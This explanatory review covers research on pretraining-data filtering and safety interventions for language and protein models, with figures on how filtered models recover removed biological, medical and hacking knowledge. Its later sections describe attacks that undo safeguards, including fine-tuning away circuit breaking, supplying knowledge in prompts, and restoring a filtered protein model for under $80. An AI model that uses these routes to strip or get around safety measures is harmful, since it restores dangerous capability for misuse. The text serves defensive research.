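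Qu and colleagues used human solutions as hints rather than as fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning long enough to fit the solutions closely made the model memorise them, and stopping early left it unable to write reliably in either its old style or the new one. So they put the opening steps of a solution into the prompt, let the model finish the problem, and rewarded it for the right answer. Half of the training problems had such a hint. What the model learned with hints carried over to the same problems without them, and its single-attempt success rate on standard competition tests rose from 48% to as much as 58%.

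### When to introduce safety data

Curated data can also shape a model's conduct, for instance through text about well-behaved AI that developers add at midtraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) intervened earlier, during pretraining. They filtered web text, rewrote harmful passages in a safer form, added examples of refusals with moral reasons, and marked unsafe text with a special tag. This cut the share of successful attacks on standard safety tests from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on general tasks.

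*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) then varied the timing. Its 1.7-billion-parameter models were trained on 600 billion tokens, switching from text judged safe to a mixture that included the rewritten passages, refusals and tags. The switch came at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

The best time to switch depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary generation, switching after 20% or 60% gave the safest models, both straight after pretraining and after learning to follow instructions. The base model that saw only safe text was the least safe. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, which can weaken safety training, switching at about 20% worked best.

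The researchers also tried a safety-aware generation method that develops ten candidate answers in parallel and repeatedly drops the half most likely to lead to the "unsafe" tag. With this method, introducing the new data from the start of training worked best, probably because the model had more time to learn what the tag meant. Introducing the data early did not visibly harm general ability. Average test scores were 37.2% when it was introduced at the start and 35.6% when it was introduced 60% of the way through.

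Models that switched earlier also saw more of the safety data, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues point out that more data didn't consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing itself matters.

Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the number of interventions fixed, though they aimed to keep knowledge out of a model rather than to teach it good conduct. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical documents from the pretraining data, then periodically used some of them for updates that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Starting these updates later in training made the knowledge harder to restore by fine-tuning. But in a model with 521 million parameters, starting at the beginning kept about 85% of the resistance gained by starting 60% of the way through, and did less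 damage to the model's knowledge of biology and its general knowledge. They suggest that larger models learn to separate medicine from neighbouring subjects sooner, so developers can suppress it earlier without harming knowledge of the others.

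## Filtering documents out of pretraining data

Developers who want to keep a dangerous subject out of a model can remove documents about it before pretraining. Companies commonly do this, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), but they seldom explain how. EleutherAI, a non-profit group that builds open models, complained in a blog post that no company reporting such filtering had described its method, how much text it removed or the measured effect on the model. The post, *Deep Ignorance*, summarises a research paper of the same name.

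In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions. The models were otherwise the same, so differences in their scores should come from the data.

The researchers targeted knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They represented it with "proxy" knowledge, which is close to the dangerous kind but harmless in itself, so they could publish most of their methods. A public test called WMDP-Bio measures this knowledge with about 1,270 multiple-choice questions.

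### How the filter works

The pretraining data consisted of about 410 million English web documents, or 500 billion tokens. Midtraining added 50 billion tokens, half from web pages and most of the rest from academic text and example instructions. The full filter has four steps:

1. **Build a blocklist.** A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read about 15,000 scientific papers that specialists had labelled as target knowledge, and listed the technical terms in each. It then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178.
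2. **Search every document.** A document with fewer than two blocklist terms stays in the training data without further checks. This cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents and 90.64% of the midtraining documents.
3. **Review the rest.** A classifier splits each remaining document into chunks and estimates the probability that a chunk contains target knowledge. If any chunk scores above a threshold, the whole document goes.
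4. **Replace what was removed.** Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models went through some of their remaining data more than once. Where the classifier was used in midtraining, the researchers also added other documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had approved.

Without the last step, a filtered model might have scored lower just because it had trained on less text, or on less science.

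The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. Training it only on scientific papers would have prepared it badly for the web, where the same facts appear in news articles, lectures and exam questions, so the researchers had a language model rewrite papers in those forms. They also added about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged and Llama had labelled.

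Developers can use the blocklist with or without the classifier. The "strong" filter removes every document the blocklist flags, which was 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in midtraining. The "weak" filter does the same in pretraining but adds the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

Running both filtering stages on all the data would add 0.83% to the computation needed to train one model, and the weak filter adds 0.61%. Preparing labelled examples and training the classifier accounted for about 70% of the larger figure, and a developer could reuse that work for later models. Testing whether a filter works takes far more computation, because it means pretraining models with and without the filter. The project's pretraining runs used a computing contract worth $476,000.

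### Why most removals can be mistakes

A filter with good error rates can still remove mostly harmless text. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are in the target domain. The filter catches 95% of the target documents and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones.

- It removes 9,500 of the 10,000 target documents and leaves 500.
- It removes 39,600 of the 990,000 harmless documents.
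- It removes 49,100 documents in all, so its precision is 9,500/49,100, or 19%.

The filter correctly keeps 96% of harmless documents, yet four in five of the documents it removes are harmless. Harmless documents outnumber target documents by 99 to 1, so the 4% removed by mistake are about four times as numerous as all the target documents.

The table below shows what moving the threshold could do. The middle row shows the filter just described, and the other rows show plausible results for a lower and a higher threshold.

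| Threshold | Recall | Harmless documents wrongly flagged | Total removed | Precision | Target documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 10% | 108,900 | 9% | 100 |
| Medium | 95% | 4% | 49,100 | 19% | 500 |
| High | 80% | 1% | 17,900 | 45% | 2,000 |

A filter makes most of its mistakes in subjects close to the target, so losing 4% of the harmless documents overall can mean losing a much larger share in those subjects. If the collection contained 100,000 harmless documents on biology and medicine, and all the mistakes fell there, the model would lose about 40% of them.

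A second check can improve precision. Suppose a classifier reviews the 49,100 flagged documents, confirms 95% of the target documents among them and clears three quarters of the harmless ones. The filter then removes 18,925 documents with a precision of 48%, but leaves 975 target documents in the data instead of 500.

On labelled test documents, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%. Its precision could be lower on the real training data, because target documents made up more than a third of the test set and are surely much rarer on the web. But it could also be higher, because the harmless test documents included many biology papers and pages that the blocklist had already flagged, which are harder to judge than ordinary web pages. The researchers didn't measure recall or precision on the training data because labelling enough of it would have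 been too difficult.

The few examined documents that the blocklist and classifier had removed together included biomedical papers, a news story about oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from being copied. The classifier's low threshold helps explain such mistakes. It removed a document if it assigned any chunk a probability above 0.0105 of containing target knowledge. With a threshold of 0.5, the share removed from midtraining fell from 4.96% to 2.02%, and the two-stage filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

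### What the filtered models knew

Counting the remaining documents doesn't show how much a model will learn from them, so the researchers tested the trained models. They asked the target questions in two ways. In one version, the model chose from four options. In the other, the researchers measured the probability the model gave each answer without showing it the alternatives. Guessing scores 25% on both. The last column is the average of four general tests, which cover academic knowledge, common sense and reading. All scores are percentages.

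| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Target: choosing an option | Target: separate answers | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong filter) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

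The filtered models all did about as well as guessing when the answers were scored separately, but they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when they could compare the options.

Some of that remaining advantage may come from clues in the questions. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models answered 405 of the questions correctly from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues excluded those 405 questions when they scored the models' choices between options, but subtler clues may remain in the other questions.

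The filter might also have removed multiple-choice exercises, leaving the models with less training on the format. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice examples, after using the blocklist to remove any on the target subject. Both models gained about 2 points on the target questions and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points, so a lack of multiple-choice training doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score.

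The losses elsewhere were small. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, compared with 44.8% for the model trained with the weak filter and 43.2% for the one trained with the strong filter. The weak filter's higher general average is probably not a real benefit, because it comes almost entirely from one reading test on which the unfiltered model scored 47.1% and 51.9% in two evaluations.

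Adding the classifier kept many harmless documents in the training data and barely weakened the filter's effect on the target domain. EleutherAI was surprised that removing nearly a tenth of the data did so little harm, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. The four general tests contain little biology, the subject most likely to be affected by the filter's mistakes, so that conclusion needs some caution. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

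The researchers also tried adding false information about the target domain during midtraining, using another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to rewrite the specialist papers with errors in them. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and on several tests it increased the model's score. The researchers suspect that the false papers still taught the model enough biological vocabulary to exploit clues in the questions, and that errors introduced one document at a time didn't add up to a coherent false belief.

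Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of a subject, lowered scores on the target questions about as much as filtering did. The main advantage of filtering was that it made models harder to retrain on the missing knowledge, although a filtered model could still use that knowledge when a prompt supplied it.

The models in this experiment were weak for their size. The unfiltered one answered 53% of the full set of target questions correctly, compared with 61% to 72% for six popular open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The questions test factual recall, which is only part of what a weapon maker would need.

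### Anthropic's experiment and its "33%"

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes an attempt to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data.

The researchers first compared several ways of recognising harmful text. Matching documents against a list of names took the least computation, and having Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge them against written rules took the most. Another method compared the predictions of an ordinary model with those of a model trained on harmful documents. If the second model predicted a new document much better than the first, the document probably resembled the harmful ones.

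The researchers scored most of these methods with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that is high only when precision and recall are both high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, but would have cost too much to run over the whole collection. The researchers instead used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

The researchers also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step after the small classifier. Models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than models trained without any filter. The researchers had no labelled web pages, so they had compared their classifiers on documents written by language models, and they suspect that real pages were too different from these. A high score on labelled examples is therefore not enough to show that a filter will work, particularly if those examples don't resemble the training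 data.

Chen and colleagues tested the small classifier alone by pretraining pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. On multiple-choice questions about the target domain, accuracy fell from 33.7% without filtering to 30.8% with it.

The researchers describe this drop of 2.9 percentage points as a 33% reduction, because they measure how far each model was above the 25% it could get by guessing:

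- Without filtering: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above guessing
- With filtering: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above guessing
- Reduction: (8.7 − 5.8)/8.7 = 33%

Subtracting the guessing score makes sense, since a model that knew nothing would still get a quarter of the answers right. But the percentage reduction can make a small change sound large. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. That puts k at about 11.6% without filtering and 7.7% with it, so neither model knew much about the subject. Each accuracy score also has a stated margin of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to two fifths.

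The same calculation for O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter gives a 50% reduction when the models chose between options. The two experiments used different models and question sets, so the results don't show that one filter was better.

At the threshold that produced the 33% reduction, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in prose, computer code, mathematics, general knowledge, or harmless chemistry and biology. Mathematics scores were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. When the filter was too aggressive, performance fell mainly in chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the targeted content.

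### Filtering in larger models

Both experiments leave open whether filtering still works as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues tested this with protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences that make up proteins much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein.

The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, giving every model the same amount of training. A public database records which organism each protein comes from, so they didn't need a classifier to guess which proteins were viral. The experiment therefore shows roughly what a very accurate filter can achieve.

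They compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation, where 1 means that the model put the mutations in exactly the right order. Between the smallest and the largest model, the correlation improved as follows:

| Proteins | Improvement without filtering | Improvement with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| From viruses | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| From other organisms | 0.232 | 0.231 |

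As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but just as much on all other proteins. Filtering therefore had a larger effect in larger models. Studies have found the same pattern in ordinary language models with up to 5 billion parameters. This is encouraging, though today's leading open models are hundreds of times larger.

Even so, larger filtered models did somewhat better on viral proteins than smaller ones. They had trained on no viral proteins, so what they learned from other proteins evidently carried over. Most of the loss from filtering came from a single family of viruses, and filtering made almost no difference for some others. A developer who looked only at the average could wrongly assume that the filter had worked for the whole target domain.

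*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) asks whether language models can develop dangerous skills from harmless data that a filter has approved, and how much data that would take. A more capable model may be able to combine facts from permitted documents into information that no single document contains.

### Knowledge with good and bad uses

Such carry-over is especially likely when a dangerous skill depends on the same knowledge as a useful one. General scientific ability can help with legitimate research or with a weapon, and Chen and colleagues leave open how far filtering can separate the two. Computer security is harder still, because fixing a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it.

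One of the few measurements from a large commercial model comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued, and traced this to security material in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both but kept general coding tasks.

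Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without those cuts. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks and the uncut version solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept 83% of the improvement over K3. Removing the material slowed the skill's growth much more than it reversed it.

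One possible reason is that Moonshot made the cuts late. Kimi's launch announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so any security knowledge from K3's pretraining would have remained. Another is that exploiting a flaw depends heavily on reading code, planning and correcting mistakes, skills the company deliberately continued to train. The biological facts that O'Brien and colleagues removed probably came from a much smaller and more distinct set of documents. Moonshot's comparison can't show how much each reason contributed.

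The cuts changed how K3.1 Pro compared with its rivals. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks, fewer than the uncut version of K3.1 Pro but more than the released one. That fits the company's stated aim of avoiding any open release that would advance the most capable hacking available anywhere (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). This aim is limited because it allows each new model to be as dangerous as the best existing one.

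Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, including organisations with old software that seldom gets a security review. If so, removing security material would hurt defenders too. Testing how well a model carries out attacks doesn't measure that harm, so a developer would also need to test how well it finds and repairs flaws.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers could also give trusted users access to a database of the removed knowledge and withhold it from everyone else. EleutherAI suggests this approach because a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. The approach wouldn't work for an open-weight model, whose users can supply whatever text they like.

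Someone still has to decide what counts as part of the target domain. O'Brien and colleagues avoided that decision by using an existing test to define the domain, and they note that in real products some information may be harmful or harmless depending on its use. A document filter also has to keep or discard each document whole, even when only a few sentences are dangerous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) addresses this second problem by filtering individual tokens.

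## Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents

A language model can learn a subject from short passages in documents about something else. OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 (2019) picked up some French this way. Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they deliberately removed non-English web pages from its 40 gigabytes of training text. About 10 megabytes of French remained, or one part in 4,000, some of it in English pages that quoted a French phrase and translated it. GPT-2 scored 11.5 for French-to-English translation on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. This was a poor score, but it beat several earlier systems trained without translated examples, the best of which scored 33.5.

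Filtering whole documents is too coarse to cut out such passages, so some filters work on individual tokens instead. OpenAI estimates that an English token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford measured how coarsely document filtering separates medical text from other text in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token. The document filter removed 18% of the documents, and about half the tokens in those were not medical. At least 59% of all documents contained some medical text but stayed in the training data.

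### Ignoring a token or hiding it

Rathi and Radford compared two ways of filtering tokens. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "Her doctor prescribed warfarin, so she cancelled the ski trip", and the filter marks "prescribed warfarin" as medical.

Loss masking excludes the model's errors on marked tokens from the training loss by giving those tokens a weight of 0, while the rest of the sentence keeps a weight of 1. The text stays coherent, but the model still uses the marked phrase "prescribed warfarin" as context for predicting what comes next, so it can learn that people who take warfarin avoid skiing.

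Removal also ignores the error on the marked medical words, but it replaces them with a token that means "hidden", so those words never appear in the model's input. The model then has to learn from sentences with gaps, which may make the remaining harmless words harder to predict.

Tokens can affect what a model learns even when they are excluded from the training loss. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment on a different problem, in which models trained on text where predictable wrong words replaced some of the correct ones. Excluding the wrong words from the loss repaired none of the damage, probably because the models still read them when predicting later words.

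### Labelling the tokens

Language models can label whole documents fairly easily, but a token filter needs a label for every word or piece of a word. Rathi and Radford got these labels from the internal activity of an existing model, Google's Gemma 2 9B:

1. **Find medical features.** A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. One language model described each feature in words, and another picked out those related to medicine. About 600 remained after the researchers dropped features with unreliable descriptions.
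2. **Mark the clearest tokens.** A token counts as medical if at least two of these features respond to it far more strongly than usual.
3. **Extend to whole phrases.** A neighbouring token also counts if at least one medical feature responds to it at all. Repeating this step marks all of "insert the catheter", for example, instead of just "catheter".
4. **Train a small classifier.** Running Gemma over the whole pretraining collection would cost too much, so the researchers used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a much cheaper classifier.

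The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. It combines two small language models, one that processes text forwards and one that processes it backwards. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.89, compared with 0.81 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the general-purpose model that O'Brien and colleagues used for their document filter.

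The researchers also had to decide what counted as medicine. Their definition, based mostly on the topics in three medical tests, includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but leaves out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. Another team could reasonably define medicine differently, and its filter would then produce a different model.

### What a compute slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained four series of models from scratch, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One series used no filter, one used a document filter, one used masking, and one used removal. Larger models trained on proportionally more text. They measured each model's error on papers from medicine, from biology (the closest field that was not filtered out), and from other fields.

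They express the loss of medical ability as a compute slowdown, which compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one that predicts medical text equally well. Suppose that unfiltered models improve as follows:

| Computing used in training | Error on medical text |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 4.00 |
| 10 units | 3.60 |
| 100 units | 3.24 |
| 1,000 units | 2.92 |

A filtered model trains with 1,000 units and has an error of 3.60. An unfiltered model needs only 10 units to do as well, so the filter causes a 100-fold slowdown (1,000/10).

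For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, removing individual tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for filtering whole documents. An unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing would have only about 22 million parameters, because model size and training text grew together.

These slowdowns correspond to much smaller differences in error, because error falls slowly as computing grows. If the pattern in the invented table above held throughout, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean an error about 50% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown an error about 17% higher. Teaching the finished model medicine would also take far less than 7,000 times the computing, because it could be fine-tuned on medical papers.

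The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, much as Maiwald and colleagues later found with protein models. Larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than smaller ones, but they improved more slowly than unfiltered models. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

### What the models lost and kept

To compare token and document filtering fairly, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with filters that removed from 3% to 50% of the tokens. When the two methods raised the error on medicine equally, token filtering did less damage to performance on biology. This is the main evidence that token filtering is more precise.

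Glarou and Jaggi tested token removal as a comparison in their work on medical knowledge, with less favourable results. For their models with 1.03 billion parameters, each filter removed a fifth of the tokens. Token removal raised the error on medical questions by 3.04, compared with 1.27 for document filtering, but it also raised the error on biology questions by 1.01, compared with 0.44. Both increases were larger by a similar factor, so token removal reduced medical ability more but wasn't clearly more selective. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Glarou and Jaggi didn't adjust the two filters to remove equal amounts of medical ability.

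Rathi and Radford also trained their largest models on the multiple-choice format and then gave them exam questions. All the filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

The gap between the two kinds of filtering was larger in free-form answers. The researchers trained the models to chat and asked them common health questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, while document filtering had a milder effect. Asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The document-filtered model's answer also mentioned food, but mixed up botulism with other kinds of food poisoning. The answer from the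 model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as the causes.

### When the labels are wrong

Even the best classifier disagreed with the Gemma-based labels on 11% of tokens, and the labels themselves contained mistakes. To test how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions. The first few added errors weakened the filter a lot, and further errors had less and less effect.

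A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold to remove nearly all of the target domain, along with much harmless text. Large models can still learn what the developer wants to keep from the remaining text, because they need fewer examples. In experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filtering gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge as the models grew. But it also made the models worse at everything, so a developer would have to use more computing power to reach the same general ability.

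Using rougher labels, where every token takes the label of its whole sentence or document, made the classifier only slightly worse. The researchers also trained a strong classifier on the output of a weak one. It outperformed the weak one when the labels were for tokens, but did worse when they were for documents. These results are useful for subjects that lack a reliable set of medical-style features to start from.

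*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a different response to bad labels. Developers keep dangerous text in the training data but steer what the model learns from it into a chosen set of parameters, which they later delete. Some of what the model learns from dangerous text that the labels miss can also end up in those parameters. The paper cites research in which methods of this kind still worked when the labels identified only half of the harmful examples.

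### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that blames botulism on social media should instead decline to answer the question. Teaching a model to decline might seem harder when it has never learned about the subject, and studies of toxic text have found that models trained on less of it are worse at recognising it.

Rathi and Radford found the reverse for medicine. They fine-tuned their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

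Their explanation is that a model can easily tell words it trained on from words it didn't. A toxic remark is harder to recognise because it often consists of ordinary words. This account fits a further test, in which the filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text, but those with token filtering were much worse than the unfiltered model at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach a token-filtered model to refuse the whole subject, but would struggle to make it refuse only part of the subject.

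Lee, Han and Yun (2026) studied that harder problem in *Mark, Don't Erase*, using hazardous biology and models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary refusal training made a 14-billion-parameter model refuse 95% of hazardous questions, but also 48% of general questions about virology. They then taught a model the hazardous answers too, but only for prompts containing a special marker, which the company would never supply to the public. Without the marker, this model refused 88% of hazardous questions and 30% of the virology questions.

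Lee and colleagues next varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training examples were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. They didn't test a model pretrained on filtered data, so this isn't a direct comparison with token filtering. The two studies are compatible if ignorance helps a model refuse an entire subject and knowledge helps it tell dangerous questions from harmless ones on the same subject. A company that leaves the knowledge in must also keep control of the model, because anyone with the parameters could use the marker.

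### Resistance to retraining

Rathi and Radford also simulated an attacker who fine-tunes a model on medical papers until it predicts them as well as an unfiltered model does. For comparison, they applied RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of the target domain, to an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens to undo document filtering as to undo RMU, 3 times as many to undo masking, and 13 times as many to undo removal.

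Glarou and Jaggi measured a much smaller advantage. Their attacker needed 1.3 to 2.2 times as many tokens to undo token removal as to undo document filtering. At 1.03 billion parameters, undoing token removal took only about 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. However, they had applied RMU to a model that already had a document filter, which made it a stronger baseline, and their largest model was smaller. The protection was slight in absolute terms, since undoing token removal took about 230,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels.

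### From medicine to dangerous knowledge

Rathi and Radford chose medicine because models this small are too weak to show clear signs of dangerous abilities. Their results show that a token filter can suppress a model's knowledge of a broad subject while preserving much of its knowledge of a related one. But medicine is common on the web, and examiners have already defined much of what the subject covers. Developers may have far fewer labelled examples of weapons knowledge, and the dangerous part may be a few steps that share nearly all their vocabulary with legitimate research.

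The classifier also identifies text about a subject, which isn't always the text that teaches the corresponding skill. Some passages may improve a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge, and this filter would leave them in. For knowledge with both good and bad uses, Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one.

Extending the results to models hundreds of times larger is riskier still. Filtering became more effective as model size increased over the range that Rathi and Radford tested, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from pages it finds with a search tool. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether models that learn from fewer examples will need more extensive filtering.

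Labelling may also be harder for a company training the world's most capable model. In these experiments, models far more capable than the ones being trained helped to label the medical content, but such a company would have no stronger model to use.

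## How easily a filtered model regains the missing knowledge

Anyone who can train a filtered model further can teach it the missing subject, and anyone who writes its prompt can paste in a text about it. Researchers have measured both routes. One team's filtered language models still lagged behind unfiltered ones after 10,000 steps of retraining, while another team restored the missing knowledge to its filtered protein models with less than $80 of computing.

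### Absent and suppressed knowledge

A chatbot that never trained on papers about dangerous viruses lacks the knowledge in them and may fail a test on the subject. A chatbot that did train on them, and whose developers later taught it to refuse questions about them, may fail the same test even though the knowledge is only suppressed and is still in its parameters.

Further training can reveal whether knowledge is suppressed or absent. Suppressed knowledge often returns quickly, sometimes after training on unrelated text, because the parameters that hold it have hardly changed. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that compares fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. If the knowledge is absent, the model has to learn it from material that contains it or lets the model work it out.

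Filters miss some documents, and a model can infer part of a subject from related subjects. The AI company Scale and its research partners report that Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left many viruses out of its training data, may still contain harmful knowledge, and that common techniques can recover it.

Filtering the training data matters most for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the parameters, users can delete the screening software and train away the refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. Any knowledge in the model is then available to anyone willing to do that work, so leaving the knowledge out is one of the few protections that can remain after release.

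### Retraining a filtered language model

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well that protection lasts by retraining their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models on the missing subject. They went twice through the 24,453 specialist papers from which the test questions had been drawn. This came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 updates, more than in any comparable earlier test they found.

All the models improved on questions about the target domain during retraining, but the filtered ones still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end. Circuit breaking, a safeguard applied to a finished model, worked as well as filtering before the retraining, but its effect disappeared after a small part of it. Earlier safeguards of this kind typically failed within a few hundred updates, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long.

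Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had nothing to do with biological weapons, undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. A business that trains an open model on its own documents could therefore accidentally remove a safeguard like circuit breaking, but would be unlikely to teach a filtered model the knowledge it lacks.

One attack, which interfered directly with the filtered models' internal activity, raised their scores without teaching them the subject. Scores rose when the models chose between four options, but not when each answer was scored separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the interference brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

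Stephen Casper, who co-led the work, made a stronger claim in an announcement by the University of Oxford (2025). He said filtering had left the model with "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even when people tried to train it further. But the model's scores did rise with further training, and O'Brien and colleagues are more careful in their blog post. They claim that the filtered model resists retraining, but they don't expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good data.

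### Supplying the text in the prompt

A filtered model can also use missing knowledge when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of specialist papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one.

Circuit breaking worked better than filtering when the prompt contained the answer, because it stops a model from processing the subject. Adding it to a filtered model therefore gave protection that filtering alone did not. But every defence tested, including this combination, failed when the researchers retrained the model and then supplied the abstracts.

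This test is limited evidence of danger because its questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so a person could have answered them without the model. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that a search tool adds little risk because the user could search directly. The experiment didn't test an AI agent that finds dozens of papers, compares them and fills in the gaps. Their argument is weaker for such an agent, which would save a non-expert much more work.

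### Restoring a protein model for 80 dollars

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, reported how quickly filtered protein models recover when retrained. Their models, which use the popular ESM-2 design, were trained without viral proteins. The larger models lost more ability as a result. For example, accuracy at predicting which parts of a viral protein touch when it folds fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8 points at 3 billion.

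The researchers then trained the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences they had withheld. They counted a model as recovered once it matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the cost of recovery for models whose training data had also excluded close relatives of viral proteins, assuming $4 an hour for an H100, a chip widely used to train AI.

| Parameters | Cost to recover at predicting hidden amino acids | Cost to recover at predicting the effects of mutations |
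|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1–1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

The costs are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals. The amino-acid column covers proteins from unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria, which were among the slowest to recover. At 650 million parameters, recovery on proteins from officially listed dangerous pathogens cost only about $4 to $6.

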